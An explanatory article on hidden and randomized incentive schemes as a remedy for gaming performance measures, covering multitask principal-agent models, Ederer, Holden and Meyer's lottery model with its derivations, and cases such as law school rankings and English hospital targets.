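# Unpredictable and Opaque Incentive Schemes as a Remedy for Gaming

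## What problem are hidden and random incentive schemes meant to solve?

An incentive scheme ties pay, rank or reputation to measured results. Most schemes are open, meaning the people under them know beforehand which results will count and by how much. Under a hidden or random scheme, a worker, school or hospital has to act without being sure what the reward will depend on. This uncertainty is meant to discourage gaming, which is exploiting a scheme for one's own gain at the expense of what its designer wants. Exams with unseen questions are a familiar example. The idea goes back at least to 1830, and economists have since modeled when it works and what its drawbacks are.

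Suppose a factory employs a machine operator to make parts and maintain the machine. Economists call the employer, who sets the rewards, the principal, and the operator, who responds to them, the agent. The employer cannot observe effort directly and must rely on performance measures, such as the number of parts made in a week or a mechanic's score for the machine's condition. If the operator earns an extra dollar for each additional part, the incentive weight on parts is one dollar. A scheme is transparent if the agent knows the weights when choosing how to work, and opaque otherwise.

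### How paying for one task costs another

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several tasks where pay depends on only some of them. Earlier models usually gave the agent a single task, so a bigger reward simply led to more effort. With several tasks, rewarding one can also draw effort away from the others, which is called the multitask problem. For example, piece rates for output can lead operators to neglect quality or abuse shared equipment. Holmstrom and Milgrom also discussed the controversy at the time over paying American teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking in order to drill the basic skills tested on standardized exams.

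How strongly the reward affects the agent's division of attention depends on the agent's costs. Suppose the operator cares only about the total attention the job takes, so that the cost is $C(t_1 + t_2)$, where $t_1$ is the attention given to parts and $t_2$ the attention given to the machine. Suppose too that each unit of attention raises the matching measure by one unit on average. Extra attention then costs the same whichever task it goes to, so the operator puts it wherever it pays best and will do some of both only if the two weights are equal. If one task pays a dollar per unit and the other ninety cents, the operator gives all the attention to the first.

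If one task is harder than the other, an operator will do both only if pay is proportional to the burden of each. A unit of maintenance that is twice as burdensome as a unit of production must pay twice as much. Economists often call this the equal compensation principle.

Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded from this that if nobody can measure maintenance, so that its weight is zero, the weight on output must be zero too. A fixed wage may then beat any bonus, even when the employer can count the parts perfectly. They used the same reasoning to explain why home remodeling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and can badly disrupt a household. A builder who earned more for speed would skimp on courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice. In their model the best contract is a fixed price, even for a builder who does not mind risk. That result assumes that the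 job is worthless to the homeowner without the unmeasured part, and that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the principal asks. The second assumption is plausible for many jobs, but where it fails, a fixed wage gets very little work done.

Even when an employer can measure both tasks, it needs to know how burdensome an operator finds each one to set the right pay for them. Often only the operator knows this, and that hidden information makes gaming worse. Suppose half of all operators find maintenance twice as burdensome as production, and the other half find production twice as burdensome as maintenance. If the employer pays double for maintenance, the first group is willing to do both tasks, but the second group does only maintenance, which they find easier and which pays more. If the employer pays the same for both tasks, all operators do only the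 task they find easier.

If the employer offered two contracts and let the operators choose, each would take the contract meant for the other, because it pays double for the work that operator finds easy. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, prove that the employer cannot fix this by adjusting the terms. As long as each contract pays a known, constant rate on each measure, no menu of contracts gets both types of operator to work at both tasks. This failure does the most harm when the tasks are complementary, meaning that each is worth more to the employer when the other is also done well, as with maintaining a machine and running it.

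A law school's place in the U.S. rankings acts as an incentive, much as a wage does for a worker. U.S. News published its formula, a weighted sum that in 2013 gave 40 percent to perceived quality, 25 percent to selectivity, 20 percent to placing graduates in jobs and 15 percent to faculty resources. The schools knew much better than the publisher which points were easiest to gain. Ederer and colleagues report that some cut the number of full-time students to raise the median test scores and grades of those they admitted, some created make-work jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment figure, and some advertised their professors' scholarship heavily to U.S. News itself. These tactics did not improve the teaching of law. In 2010 U.S. News signaled that it would no longer be fully transparent about key details of its method, though it was still publishing the main weights three years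 later.

### Ways of keeping the agent unsure

The proposed remedy is for the principal to keep the operator unsure whether the bonus will depend on the parts produced or the condition of the machine. The operator then risks losing the bonus by neglecting either one.

| Form | What the agent knows when choosing effort | What stays open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery over known formulas (ex ante randomization) | The formulas and the odds | Which formula the draw will pick | A coin toss decides whether parts or maintenance earns the larger bonus |
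| Concealed criteria | The general aims | The exact measures or their weights | English hospital ratings in their first two years |
| Unannounced sampling | The whole field that may come up | Which part the examiner will look at, or when | Unseen examinations, snap inspections of prisons |
| Discretion after the fact (ex post discretion) | That the principal will decide once the results are in | What the principal will decide | An employer looks over the year's figures, then chooses which to reward |
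| Unstated odds | The possible formulas | Which one will apply, and how likely each is | An employer announces that one of two measures will count and says no more |

Real schemes mix these forms. Drivers can often find out where speed cameras are, but not whether a given camera is running (sampling) or what speed will trigger it (a concealed threshold). Similarly, one explanation for why courts often prefer somewhat vague standards to exact rules is that an exact rule shows people how to follow its wording while defeating its purpose. The forms also differ in how far they bind the principal. An employer who has promised a coin toss must accept the result, while one who keeps discretion can choose whatever suits the firm after seeing the figures, so the operator also has to guess the employer's motives.

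### Risk, its price, and ambiguity

Why should a coin toss change how anyone works? Consider an operator who cares only about average pay. A fair toss between two dollars for each part and two dollars for each point of machine condition is worth, on average, one dollar for either. Such an operator treats the lottery as a published scheme with equal weights, and goes on doing whatever is easier. The toss makes a difference only to someone who dislikes the chance of a bad draw, and that dislike is the engine of the two-task model that Ederer and colleagues build. (An examiner who has room to test only some topics faces a different calculation, which the economist Edward Lazear modeled in 2006.)

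Risk aversion means preferring a sure payment to a gamble with the same average. A risk-averse operator would rather have \$500 for certain than a coin toss between \$400 and \$600. Such a person might accept the toss if it paid \$10 more on average, and that extra \$10 is the risk premium. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, with a single measure, the premium is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, r\, \alpha^2 \sigma^2,$$

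where $r$ stands for how strongly the agent dislikes risk, $\alpha$ is the incentive weight, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the luck and error in the measure. Because the weight enters as a square, doubling it quadruples the premium. Even an ordinary published bonus therefore has a price, since a run of bad steel can cut the count of parts through no fault of the operator, and the more luck there is in a measure the weaker the bonus on it should be.

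An opaque scheme adds a second risk for the operator, who already faces bad luck in the measures and now does not know which of them will count. Ederer and colleagues call the popular argument for opacity incomplete because the uncertainty that discourages neglect also makes the job less attractive, so the principal has to pay more to fill it.

Under ambiguity, the operator knows even less than under a lottery. With a fair coin, the operator knows the odds but not the outcome, and can work out what each way of dividing the week is worth on average. When the employer says only that one of the two measures will count, the operator does not know the odds. One operator may assume an even chance, while another may suspect that the employer always counts parts in the end, and so neglect the machine. A lottery with stated odds prevents such guesses, at least for an agent who believes the principal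 will run the draw honestly.

### From Bentham to the hospital targets

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that uncertainty about which part of the field an examiner will test gives civil service candidates the greatest inducement to study, "making aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part" (quoted by Ederer and colleagues). Bentham also wanted inspections to be random. But he did not favor secrecy in general, and his plans for prisons in the 1790s included publishing how well they performed.

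The political scientist Christopher Hood later named the idea "contrived randomness." Hood's *Control Over Bureaucracy* (1995) lists it as one of four basic ways to control public administration, alongside competition, mutuality (colleagues keeping watch on one another) and review (formal oversight). A 2004 book that Hood co-edited, quoted in Fourcultures' blog post *Four types of institutional control*, defines it as controlling people by "more or less deliberately making their lives unpredictable in some way." According to Scott's *Regulating the Public Sector*, Hood considered the method under-used but found it in many systems, for example where governments reassign tax officials at random or inspect schools without notice.

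Hood took the four types from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, whose theory of culture describes four ways of life. Contrived randomness corresponds to fatalism, which is slightly worrying because fatalists do not usually try very hard. Hood's own, more general warning was that each type tends to have worse side effects the more a government relies on it.

The best-known modern application of the idea was in English hospitals. From 2001 the government rated health service organizations from zero to three stars, using about 50 kinds of targets, and managers with poor ratings risked being publicly shamed or fired. The fifth and last set of ratings appeared in July 2005 (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*). For the first two sets, managers knew the government's priorities but learned exactly how it would score their organizations only about a week before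 the ratings were published. A new regulator then took over and, in response to demands for openness, listed the targets during the year they applied to. Critics wanted the full specification before the year began.

Bevan and Hood (2004), in *Targets, inspections, and transparency*, argued for some unpredictability in how performance is assessed, but not for randomizing everything. They compared it to an unseen examination, for which the safest course is to study the whole syllabus. They also retold the story, probably apocryphal, of a Soviet factory that made only enormous nails because its target was in tonnes. They suggested that giant nails would have been a risky choice if the manager had not known whether the planners would count tonnes or nails. But an inspection announced in advance makes an organization examine itself beforehand, and a surprise visit loses that benefit. Managers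 may also stop planning and start behaving like lottery players if their environment becomes too unpredictable, a response that fits Hood's account of fatalism.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collects the available evidence on how bad the gaming was. Reported performance had improved sharply. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004. But a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the targets left out, and its incident forms recorded 25 patients who lost their vision over two years as a result. Without a systematic audit, nobody can say how much of the improvement was genuine.

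The eye clinic is a clear example of the multitask problem, and uncertainty about whether follow-up visits would count might well have protected its patients. Uncertainty about the weights would have done little to prevent the altered ambulance times, because a trust that is willing to alter its records can alter all of them. The evidence that openness was to blame is also weak. Bevan and Hood thought that publishing targets in real time had made gaming worse, but the National Audit Office had already reported in 2001, before anyone published the target lists, that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, three of them for some three years or more.

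Bevan and Hood eventually proposed a scheme "transparent in process and in retrospect but not in real time." In a lottery, for example, players can know exactly how the draw works without knowing which numbers will come up. To deal with falsified figures, Bevan and Hood also called for regular audits of the data and visits from inspectors, sometimes at random.

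## How can not knowing which task will be paid make an agent balance effort?

A risk-averse operator who does not know whether parts or maintenance will earn the bonus can reduce the risk to that bonus by doing some of both. Ederer and colleagues call this motive self-insurance. Their model gives a formula for how evenly an operator will divide the work when a lottery decides which task earns the bonus. The model also explains why no set of published rates gets the same result from every operator.

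### The job, the operators and the employer

The operator puts effort $e_1$ into making parts and effort $e_2$ into maintaining the machine. The employer sees only two performance measures,

$$x_1 = e_1 + \varepsilon_1, \qquad x_2 = e_2 + \varepsilon_2,$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ stand for luck and measurement error. Both errors have a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and their correlation $\rho$ is zero or positive. The correlation would be positive if, for example, a batch of bad steel both lowered the parts count and damaged the machine.

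Half of all operators are parts-minded, meaning that they find parts easier, and the other half are maintenance-minded. In money terms, effort costs a parts-minded operator

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 + \lambda e_2)^2,$$

and it costs a maintenance-minded operator the mirror image, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda e_1 + e_2)^2$. The number $\lambda$, which is at least 1, is the burden of the harder task relative to the easier one. If $\lambda$ is 1.2, a unit of the harder task is 20 percent more burdensome. The employer knows $\lambda$ but not which operator is which.

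The sum inside the brackets, which Ederer and colleagues call aggregate effort, is total effort with the harder task counted $\lambda$ times. The cost is half the square of this sum, so each extra unit of aggregate effort adds more to the cost than the one before. Because the cost depends only on this sum, an operator can replace one unit of effort on the harder task with $\lambda$ units on the easier one without changing the cost.

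The operator's utility from a wage $w$ is

$$U = -\exp[-r(w - \text{cost of effort})],$$

where a larger $r$ means a stronger dislike of risk. With this function, people's attitude to a gamble does not depend on how much money they already have. The fixed part of the wage therefore has no effect on effort, and the employer can set it just high enough for the operator to accept the job.

The employer's benefit from the work, before paying the wage, is

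$$\frac{\delta\,\underline{e} + \bar{e}}{\delta + 1},$$

where $\underline{e}$ is the smaller of the two efforts and $\bar{e}$ the larger. The number $\delta$, also at least 1, measures how complementary the tasks are. If it is 1, the employer cares only about the total. As it grows, the benefit comes closer to depending on the smaller effort alone.

Even in this model, balanced effort is not always better for the employer. Suppose an operator is willing to supply aggregate effort $A$. If the operator divides it equally, each task receives $A/(1+\lambda)$, which is also the employer's benefit. If the operator spends all of it on the easier task, the employer's benefit is $A/(1+\delta)$. Equal effort is therefore better only if $\delta$ is greater than $\lambda$, that is, if the employer's need for balance is stronger than the operator's preference for one of the tasks.

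Two more assumptions rule out easy solutions. The employer cannot hire a different person for each task, because coordinating them would be too difficult. And once any lottery is over, the wage must follow a linear formula, $\alpha + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$, where $\alpha$ is the fixed part and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the incentive weights.

### Why published rates cannot work for everyone

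Suppose the employer can tell the operators apart. It can pay a parts-minded operator $\beta$ for each part and $\lambda\beta$ for each point of maintenance, so that the higher rate exactly offsets the extra burden of maintenance. This operator will supply an aggregate effort of $\beta$ and will not care how it is divided between the tasks. Ederer and colleagues assume that an indifferent operator will choose the division the employer prefers, which is $\beta/(1+\lambda)$ on each task. This assumption favors published contracts, since the operator would lose nothing by doing only one of the tasks. A maintenance-minded operator gets the same contract with the two rates swapped.

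If the employer cannot tell the operators apart and lets them choose between the two contracts, each takes the one meant for the other. For example, let $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 1.2$. The fixed pay and the risk from measurement error are the same in both contracts, so they can be left out. A parts-minded operator who takes the intended contract earns 1, bears an effort cost of 0.5, and nets 0.5. Under the other contract, which pays 1.2 for each part, the same operator makes 1.2 units of parts, does no maintenance, earns 1.44, bears an effort cost of 0.72, and nets 0.72. A maintenance-minded operator gains just as much by switching the other way.

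The employer might try to correct this by adding 0.22 to the fixed pay in the contract meant for parts-minded operators, which makes them willing to take it. But that contract pays extra for maintenance, so it was already worth 0.72 to maintenance-minded operators, compared with 0.5 from the contract meant for them. The raise increases the 0.72 to 0.94. Everyone chooses the same contract, and half of them do nothing but maintenance.

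The proof that no other terms work either takes only a few lines. Write $V_1(C_2)$ for what a parts-minded operator (type 1) gains from the contract meant for maintenance-minded ones (type 2), and so on. If each type is to work at both tasks, its contract must pay $\lambda$ times as much for the task it finds harder. Each contract is then worth more to the other type, for whom the better-paid task is the easy one, so $V_1(C_2) > V_2(C_2)$ and $V_2(C_1) > V_1(C_1)$. If each type is also to choose its own contract, then $V_1(C_1) \ge V_1(C_2)$ and $V_2(C_2) \ge V_2(C_1)$. Putting these together gives

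$$V_1(C_1) \ge V_1(C_2) > V_2(C_2) \ge V_2(C_1) > V_1(C_1),$$

which is impossible, because a number cannot be greater than itself. This is Lemma 2 of the paper. It holds for any fixed pay, any incentive weights, and any $\lambda$ above 1, however slightly.

### The best published menus

An employer who has to publish the rates can still choose between two fairly good menus of contracts. One is what Ederer and colleagues call the symmetric transparent menu, where the employer gives up on balancing effort. One contract pays for parts and the other for maintenance, and each operator takes the contract for the task they find easier and does only that task.

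If the errors in the two measures are correlated, each of these contracts also deducts $\rho\beta$ for every unit of the other measure. A parts-minded operator on the parts contract does no maintenance, so a good maintenance reading can only be luck, and the same luck has probably raised the parts count too. The deduction therefore acts as a kind of insurance, lowering the wage a little when luck is good and raising it a little when luck is bad. With a correlation of 0.5, it removes a quarter of the wage's variance.

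The asymmetric transparent menu gets balance from half of the operators. Maintenance-minded operators receive a contract that pays $\lambda$ times as much for parts as for maintenance, and they do equal amounts of both. Parts-minded operators receive a contract that pays only for parts, again with a deduction if the errors are correlated. But the contract for maintenance-minded operators tempts them, because it pays so well for parts. To keep them from taking it, the employer has to make the parts contract more generous than it would otherwise need to be. If the rate for maintenance in the balanced contract is $\beta_2$, a parts-minded operator ends up better off by

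$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda^2 - 1)\beta_2^2,$$

which is 0.22 when $\lambda$ is 1.2 and $\beta_2$ is 1. Economists call this an information rent, since the operator receives it only for knowing something that the employer does not.

Proposition 1 of the paper gives the value of $\delta$ above which the asymmetric menu is the better of the two. If the measures contain no error, this threshold is $\lambda(\lambda+1) - 1$, or 1.64 when $\lambda$ is 1.2. An employer who could tell the operators apart would want balance from all of them once $\delta$ exceeded 1.2. So for any $\delta$ between 1.2 and 1.64, being unable to tell them apart changes the best published scheme from one in which every operator balances effort to one in which none does. Noisier measures raise the threshold, because a contract that pays for both tasks exposes the operator to the errors in both.

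The proposition also shows that published schemes are fragile. Equal rates leave the operators indifferent and willing to balance when $\lambda$ is exactly 1, but make every operator specialize completely when $\lambda$ is 1.001. The best menu the employer can then publish is clearly worse than the contract for $\lambda = 1$, even though the operators' preferences have hardly changed.

### Paying by lottery

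Under ex ante randomization, the employer promises before the work begins to toss a fair coin between two formulas:

$$w = \alpha + \beta x_1 + k\beta x_2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad w = \alpha + \beta x_2 + k\beta x_1.$$

The operator is paid the full rate $\beta$ on the measure that wins the toss and $k$ times that rate on the other, where $k$ lies between $-1$ and 1. If $k$ is 0, only the winning measure counts. If $k$ were 1, the two formulas would be the same and there would be no lottery. If $k$ is negative, a higher score on the losing measure reduces the operator's pay.

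Every operator gets the same contract, so the employer no longer has to find out which task each one prefers. Offering a choice of lotteries with different odds doesn't help, because operators would choose the lottery that favored their easier task, face less uncertainty, and balance their effort less. A single fair coin toss is best whenever $\delta$ is greater than $\lambda$.

Suppose $\lambda = 1.2$, $r = 4$, $\beta = 1$ and $k = 0$, and an operator plans to put 0.455 units of effort into the easier task and none into the harder one. Apart from luck in the measures, the bonus will be 0.455 if the coin selects the easier task and zero if it selects the harder one. The average bonus is 0.227, but the operator is risk-averse enough to accept a sure 0.136 instead. An extra cent is worth about six times as much to the operator when the coin selects the harder task as when it selects the easier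 one.

Effort on the harder task raises the bonus only when the coin lands the wrong way, which is when an extra cent is worth more to the operator. That effort is only 1.2 times as burdensome as effort on the easier task, so the operator shifts some effort to the harder one. This brings the two possible bonuses closer together and narrows the gap between what an extra cent is worth in the bad case and in the good one. The operator stops when the cent is worth exactly 1.2 times as much in the bad case, because shifting more effort would add more burden than the extra safety is worth. Self-insurance is therefore partial, and the easier task still gets more effort.

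### Deriving the two efforts

The same reasoning gives exact formulas. From here on, $\bar{e}$ is effort on the operator's easier task and $\underline{e}$ effort on the harder one. Write $m_g$ for the expected value to the operator of a little more money when the toss favors the easier task, and $m_b$ for its value when the toss favors the harder task. An extra unit of effort on the easier task brings in $\beta$ in the good case and $k\beta$ in the bad case. At the best choice, this gain must equal the extra cost of effort:

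$$\beta m_g + k\beta m_b = (\bar{e} + \lambda\underline{e})(m_g + m_b).$$

For the harder task the two rates change places, and the cost is $\lambda$ times as high:

$$k\beta m_g + \beta m_b = \lambda(\bar{e} + \lambda\underline{e})(m_g + m_b).$$

Adding the two equations gives $\beta(1+k)(m_g + m_b)$ on the left and $(1+\lambda)(\bar{e} + \lambda\underline{e})(m_g + m_b)$ on the right. The common factor cancels, leaving aggregate effort:

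$$\bar{e} + \lambda\underline{e} = \frac{\beta(1+k)}{\lambda+1}.$$

Risk aversion does not appear in this formula because the total reward for raising both efforts together is certain. However the coin lands, one task earns $\beta$ and the other earns $k\beta$. Risk aversion affects how the operator divides the work but not its total burden.

For the division, divide the second equation by the first. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2014, Ederer and colleagues spell out this step as an application of the equal compensation principle, with each payment weighted by how much the operator needs the money when it arrives. The result simplifies to

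$$\frac{m_b}{m_g} = \frac{\lambda - k}{1 - k\lambda}.$$

The operator earns $\beta(1-k)(\bar{e} - \underline{e})$ more in the good case than in the bad one. With the utility function above, this makes money more valuable in the bad case by a factor of $\exp[r\beta(1-k)(\bar{e} - \underline{e})]$. Setting that equal to the ratio on the right and taking logarithms gives the effort gap:

$$\bar{e} - \underline{e} = \frac{\ln\left[\dfrac{\lambda - k}{1 - k\lambda}\right]}{r\beta(1-k)}.$$

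These two formulas are the core of the paper's Proposition 2, and they apply as long as the operator does some of both tasks. Neither formula includes the size of the errors or their correlation. The errors add the same risk to the wage under both outcomes of the toss, so they give the operator no reason to prefer one task to the other.

In the example, aggregate effort is $1/2.2$, or about 0.455, and the gap is $\ln(1.2)/4$, or about 0.046. The operator therefore puts about 0.231 into the easier task and 0.186 into the harder one. A published contract that paid 0.455 for each unit of either measure would produce the same aggregate effort and tire the operator equally, but the operator would put all 0.455 into the easier task.

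An early draft of the work, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2009), in *Gaming and Strategic Ambiguity in Incentive Provision*, treats separately the simple lottery in which only one measure counts. With $k = 0$, the two efforts are

$$\bar{e} = \frac{\beta}{(\lambda+1)^2} + \frac{\lambda\ln\lambda}{r\beta(\lambda+1)}, \qquad \underline{e} = \frac{\beta}{(\lambda+1)^2} - \frac{\ln\lambda}{r\beta(\lambda+1)}.$$

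An agent puts some effort into the harder task only if $r\beta^2$ is greater than $(\lambda+1)\ln\lambda$, which is about 0.40 for $\lambda = 1.2$. The operator in the example has $r\beta^2 = 4$, well above this threshold. But an operator with $r = 0.3$ would do only the easier task, despite disliking risk, so a lottery can fail completely if agents are only mildly risk-averse.

### What widens or narrows the gap

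The table changes one number at a time from the example.

| Change | Effort on easier task | Effort on harder task | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\lambda = 1.2$, $r = 4$, $\beta = 1$, $k = 0$) | 0.231 | 0.186 | 0.046 |
| Less risk aversion, $r = 1$ | 0.306 | 0.124 | 0.182 |
| More risk aversion, $r = 8$ | 0.219 | 0.196 | 0.023 |
| Half the rate, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.153 | 0.062 | 0.091 |
| Double the rate, $\beta = 2$ | 0.426 | 0.403 | 0.023 |
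| Stronger preference, $\lambda = 2$ | 0.227 | 0.053 | 0.173 |
| Losing measure earns half, $k = 0.5$ | 0.463 | 0.183 | 0.280 |
| Losing measure counts against, $k = -0.5$ | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.010 |

A more risk-averse operator splits effort more evenly, because they mind a bad draw more. As risk aversion grows without limit, the operator comes to care only about the lower of the two possible wages. As long as $k$ is below $1/\lambda$, they raise that wage by working on whichever task is behind, so effort becomes equal.

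A higher rate $\beta$ also narrows the gap, because more money depends on the toss. Doubling $\beta$ has the same effect on the gap as doubling $r$, since only their product appears in the formula. But a higher rate also makes the operator work harder at both tasks. A very small bonus will therefore produce little effort and little balance, even when the operator has no idea which task will count.

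A stronger preference for one task widens the gap in effort between the two, because balancing them is then harder on the operator. If $\lambda$ is 2, the harder task gets less than a quarter of the effort the easier one gets, even though the operator is just as risk-averse as before. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the gap disappears.

Raising $k$ brings the two formulas closer together, so there is less risk to insure against and the gap widens. The lottery stops working once $k$ reaches $1/\lambda$, which is 0.83 in the example. Suppose $k$ is 0.9. Even when the toss favors the harder task, that task pays only 1.11 times as much as the easier one but is 1.2 times as burdensome. An operator who knew the draw in advance would do only the easier task either way, so not knowing it makes no difference. This limit applies to every operator, and one with $r = 4$ gives up on the harder task well before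 $k$ reaches it.

In the table, a larger $k$ also raises total pay and so the amount of work. Adjusting $\beta$ to hold aggregate effort at 0.455 isolates the effect of $k$ on balance. With $k = -0.5$ and $\beta = 2$, the efforts are 0.209 and 0.204. With $k = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.67$, they are 0.436 and 0.016, so the operator does little work on the harder task. Letting the losing measure earn half the rate removes almost all of the balance in this example. The employer may still want a larger $k$, because paying for both measures evens out their errors and makes the wage less risky.

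With more than two tasks, the employer can vary how many the draw selects. Ederer and colleagues extend the model to jobs with any number of tasks, where each operator particularly dislikes one. Selecting fewer tasks, while holding aggregate effort constant, makes the disliked task riskier to neglect, as lowering $k$ does. Economists use this method to pay participants in their own experiments. In Healy and Pate (2011), which Ederer and colleagues mention, participants completed four tasks knowing that a random draw would decide which one they were paid for. The method encourages participants to concentrate throughout and saves the experimenter from paying for every task.

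### How much depends on the assumptions

The employer needs to know much less under the lottery than under a published menu. Suppose it believes that $\lambda$ is 1.2 when it is really 1.21. Under the asymmetric menu, maintenance-minded operators would stop making parts, because parts would pay slightly too little for the trouble. If $\lambda$ were really 1.19, they would make only parts. Under the lottery in the example, a true value of 1.21 would lower effort on the harder task from 0.186 to 0.183. This robustness is probably what makes the lottery most useful in practice, since employers rarely know exactly how much more burdensome their staff find one task than another.

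Whether published rates fail completely depends heavily on how easily operators can exchange one kind of effort for the other. Ederer and colleagues also consider operators who get tired of doing only one thing. They add a number $s$ to the cost of effort, where 1 means that the two efforts are perfect substitutes and 0 means that work on one task does not make the other more burdensome. Lemma 2 still holds if $s\lambda$ is at least 1, which requires an $s$ of at least 0.83 for $\lambda = 1.2$ and at least 0.99 for $\lambda = 1.01$. A tiny preference therefore ruins every published menu only when the tasks are almost perfectly interchangeable for the person doing them. If $s$ is lower, equal published rates already get everyone to do some of both tasks, and the lottery only makes the division more even.

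The lottery produces more even effort than equal published rates whenever the operator does some of both tasks. This holds for any risk-averse utility function and any errors that affect the two measures symmetrically.

The lottery's effect on balance depends on more effort leading to a larger bonus, not just to a better chance of a fixed one. In a model by MacDonald and Marx (2001), each task either succeeds or fails, and effort changes only the probability of success. Ederer and colleagues point out that a lottery over which task to reward would do nothing there. Suppose the bonus is \$1,000 for success at whichever task the coin selects. A slightly better chance of success at maintenance is worth just as much to an operator who is already very likely to succeed at making parts as to one who is unlikely to succeed at either. Every way of dividing the effort leads to \$1,000 or nothing,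 so a more even division does not bring the possible payments closer together. Many real rewards are of this kind, including promotions, pass marks and prizes, and this kind of self-insurance gives no reason to expect a lottery over them to improve balance.

The most serious objection is that the lottery's advantage depends on limiting the employer to a straight-line wage. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that, if the employer could use any formula, some published contract would give operators the same incentives as the lottery and cost less. The employer would use both measures to calculate what sure payment the operator would consider as good as the coin toss, and pay that. In the example, an operator whose measures came out at 0.455 and 0 would receive 0.136 instead of a toss between 0.455 and nothing. This would cost less because the employer would no longer have to compensate operators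 for the risk of the toss.

They reply that such a formula would be complicated to describe and hard to understand, and cite experiments by Abeler and Jäger (2015) in which people facing complex incentive schemes chose efforts further from the most profitable level than people facing simple ones. The employer would also need to know how risk-averse its operators were to write the formula, but could toss a coin between two simple rates without knowing this. These are good practical reasons to use a lottery. In the model, though, operators balance their effort because uneven results leave them worse off, and a lottery is one fairly simple way to bring that about. If an employer can find an open rule that does the same and that people understand, the model gives no reason to keep the rates uncertain.

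## When is better balance worth the extra risk?

A lottery over pay rates leads operators to divide their effort more evenly, but it also makes their wages riskier, so the employer has to pay them more to accept that risk. Economists already had a general argument against such lotteries, which limits the case Ederer and colleagues can make for theirs.

### Replacing the lottery with a sure payment

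An employer that could use any pay formula would not need the coin toss. If the results left an operator facing an even chance of $w_1$ or $w_2$, it could pay the certainty equivalent instead, which is the sure wage $w$ that the operator values exactly as much as the gamble:

$$u(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}u(w_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(w_2).$$

Every way of working would be worth as much to the operator as before, so effort would not change, and the employer would save the risk premium.

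This argument assumes that people's attitude to gambles over money does not depend on how hard they have worked. Suppose instead that idle operators dislike gambles more than hard-working operators do. The employer cannot see effort, so it has to offer both the same sure payment for the same results. If that payment were as good as the lottery for a hard-working operator, it would be better than the lottery for an idle one, so replacing the lottery with it would make idleness more attractive. Ederer and colleagues attribute this exception to *Information and Incentives* (Gjesdal, 1982) and *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Hart and Grossman, 1983). In models with one task and no limit on the form of the contract, a lottery can be optimal only if the agent's tolerance for risk varies with effort.

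Arnott and Stiglitz (1988), in *Randomization with Asymmetric Information*, studied an insurer that cannot see how carefully its clients avoid accidents. They showed that a random payout is never worthwhile if a client's utility is the value of money minus the burden of taking care. With other utility functions, it can be worthwhile if uncertainty about the payout makes clients more careful and the benefit of that extra care outweighs their dislike of the risk. They also observed that random contracts are rarer in practice than the theory suggests, which made them doubt some of its standard assumptions.

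The timing of the draw matters too. Fellingham, Kwon and Newman (1984), in *Ex ante Randomization in Agency Models*, found that the condition on utility which rules out a draw after the agent has acted does not rule out one before. An early draw cannot help with balance, though, because an operator who already knows that parts will earn the bonus has no reason to insure against the alternative. (These older papers call a draw after the work "ex post." Ederer and colleagues call the same arrangement ex ante randomization, because the employer commits to it beforehand.)

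The exception does not apply to the two-task model. The operator's utility there is $-\exp(-rw)\cdot\exp(r \times \text{cost of effort})$, so effort multiplies the value of every wage by the same factor and leaves the attitude to gambles unchanged. When only the winning measure counts ($k = 0$), the certainty equivalent is

$$w = \alpha + \beta\,\frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} - \frac{1}{r}\ln\cosh\!\left[\frac{r\beta(x_1 - x_2)}{2}\right].$$

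The last term is zero when the two measures are equal and grows as they move apart, so this published contract pays for their average and deducts for any imbalance.

Suppose the operator is the same as before, with $\lambda = 1.2$, $r = 4$, $\beta = 1$ and $k = 0$, and that $\delta = 3$ and the errors are uncorrelated with variance 0.02. The employer then earns a profit of about 0.053 with the lottery. With the published formula, the operator would do exactly the same work and the employer would earn about 0.073, a saving of about 0.02.

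### Why keep to simple formulas?

The case for the lottery therefore depends on restricting the employer to linear pay. Ederer and colleagues defend this restriction by citing the complexity and fragility of other formulas. The economist James Mirrlees showed that a scheme with two wage levels, one of them a severe penalty for very bad results, could in theory work almost perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom replied in 1987 that it could perform quite badly if the model's assumptions were even slightly wrong.

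Later work supports linear pay for principals who know little. Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, considers a principal who knows the average result of each level of effort on several tasks but not how the results vary around it. Linear pay is a sound choice if this principal wants to do as well as possible in the worst case. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, find a reason to randomize. In their model, the principal knows only some of the things the agent could do, and a lottery over linear contracts can guarantee the principal much more than any single contract. But their agent doesn't mind risk, so the gain doesn't come from self-insurance.

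These arguments are weaker for an employer who knows roughly how its measures behave. For a very risk-averse operator, the formula above is nearly the same as basing pay on whichever measure is lower, a rule most people could understand.

MacDonald and Marx (2001), in *Adverse Specialization*, reached a similar rule without restricting pay to linear formulas. In their model, the agent would rather specialize in one task, but the principal needs both done. Each task either succeeds or fails. The best contract gives large rewards only for succeeding at both, so the agent treats the tasks as complementary. It is also typically nonmonotone, so a better result does not always bring higher pay.

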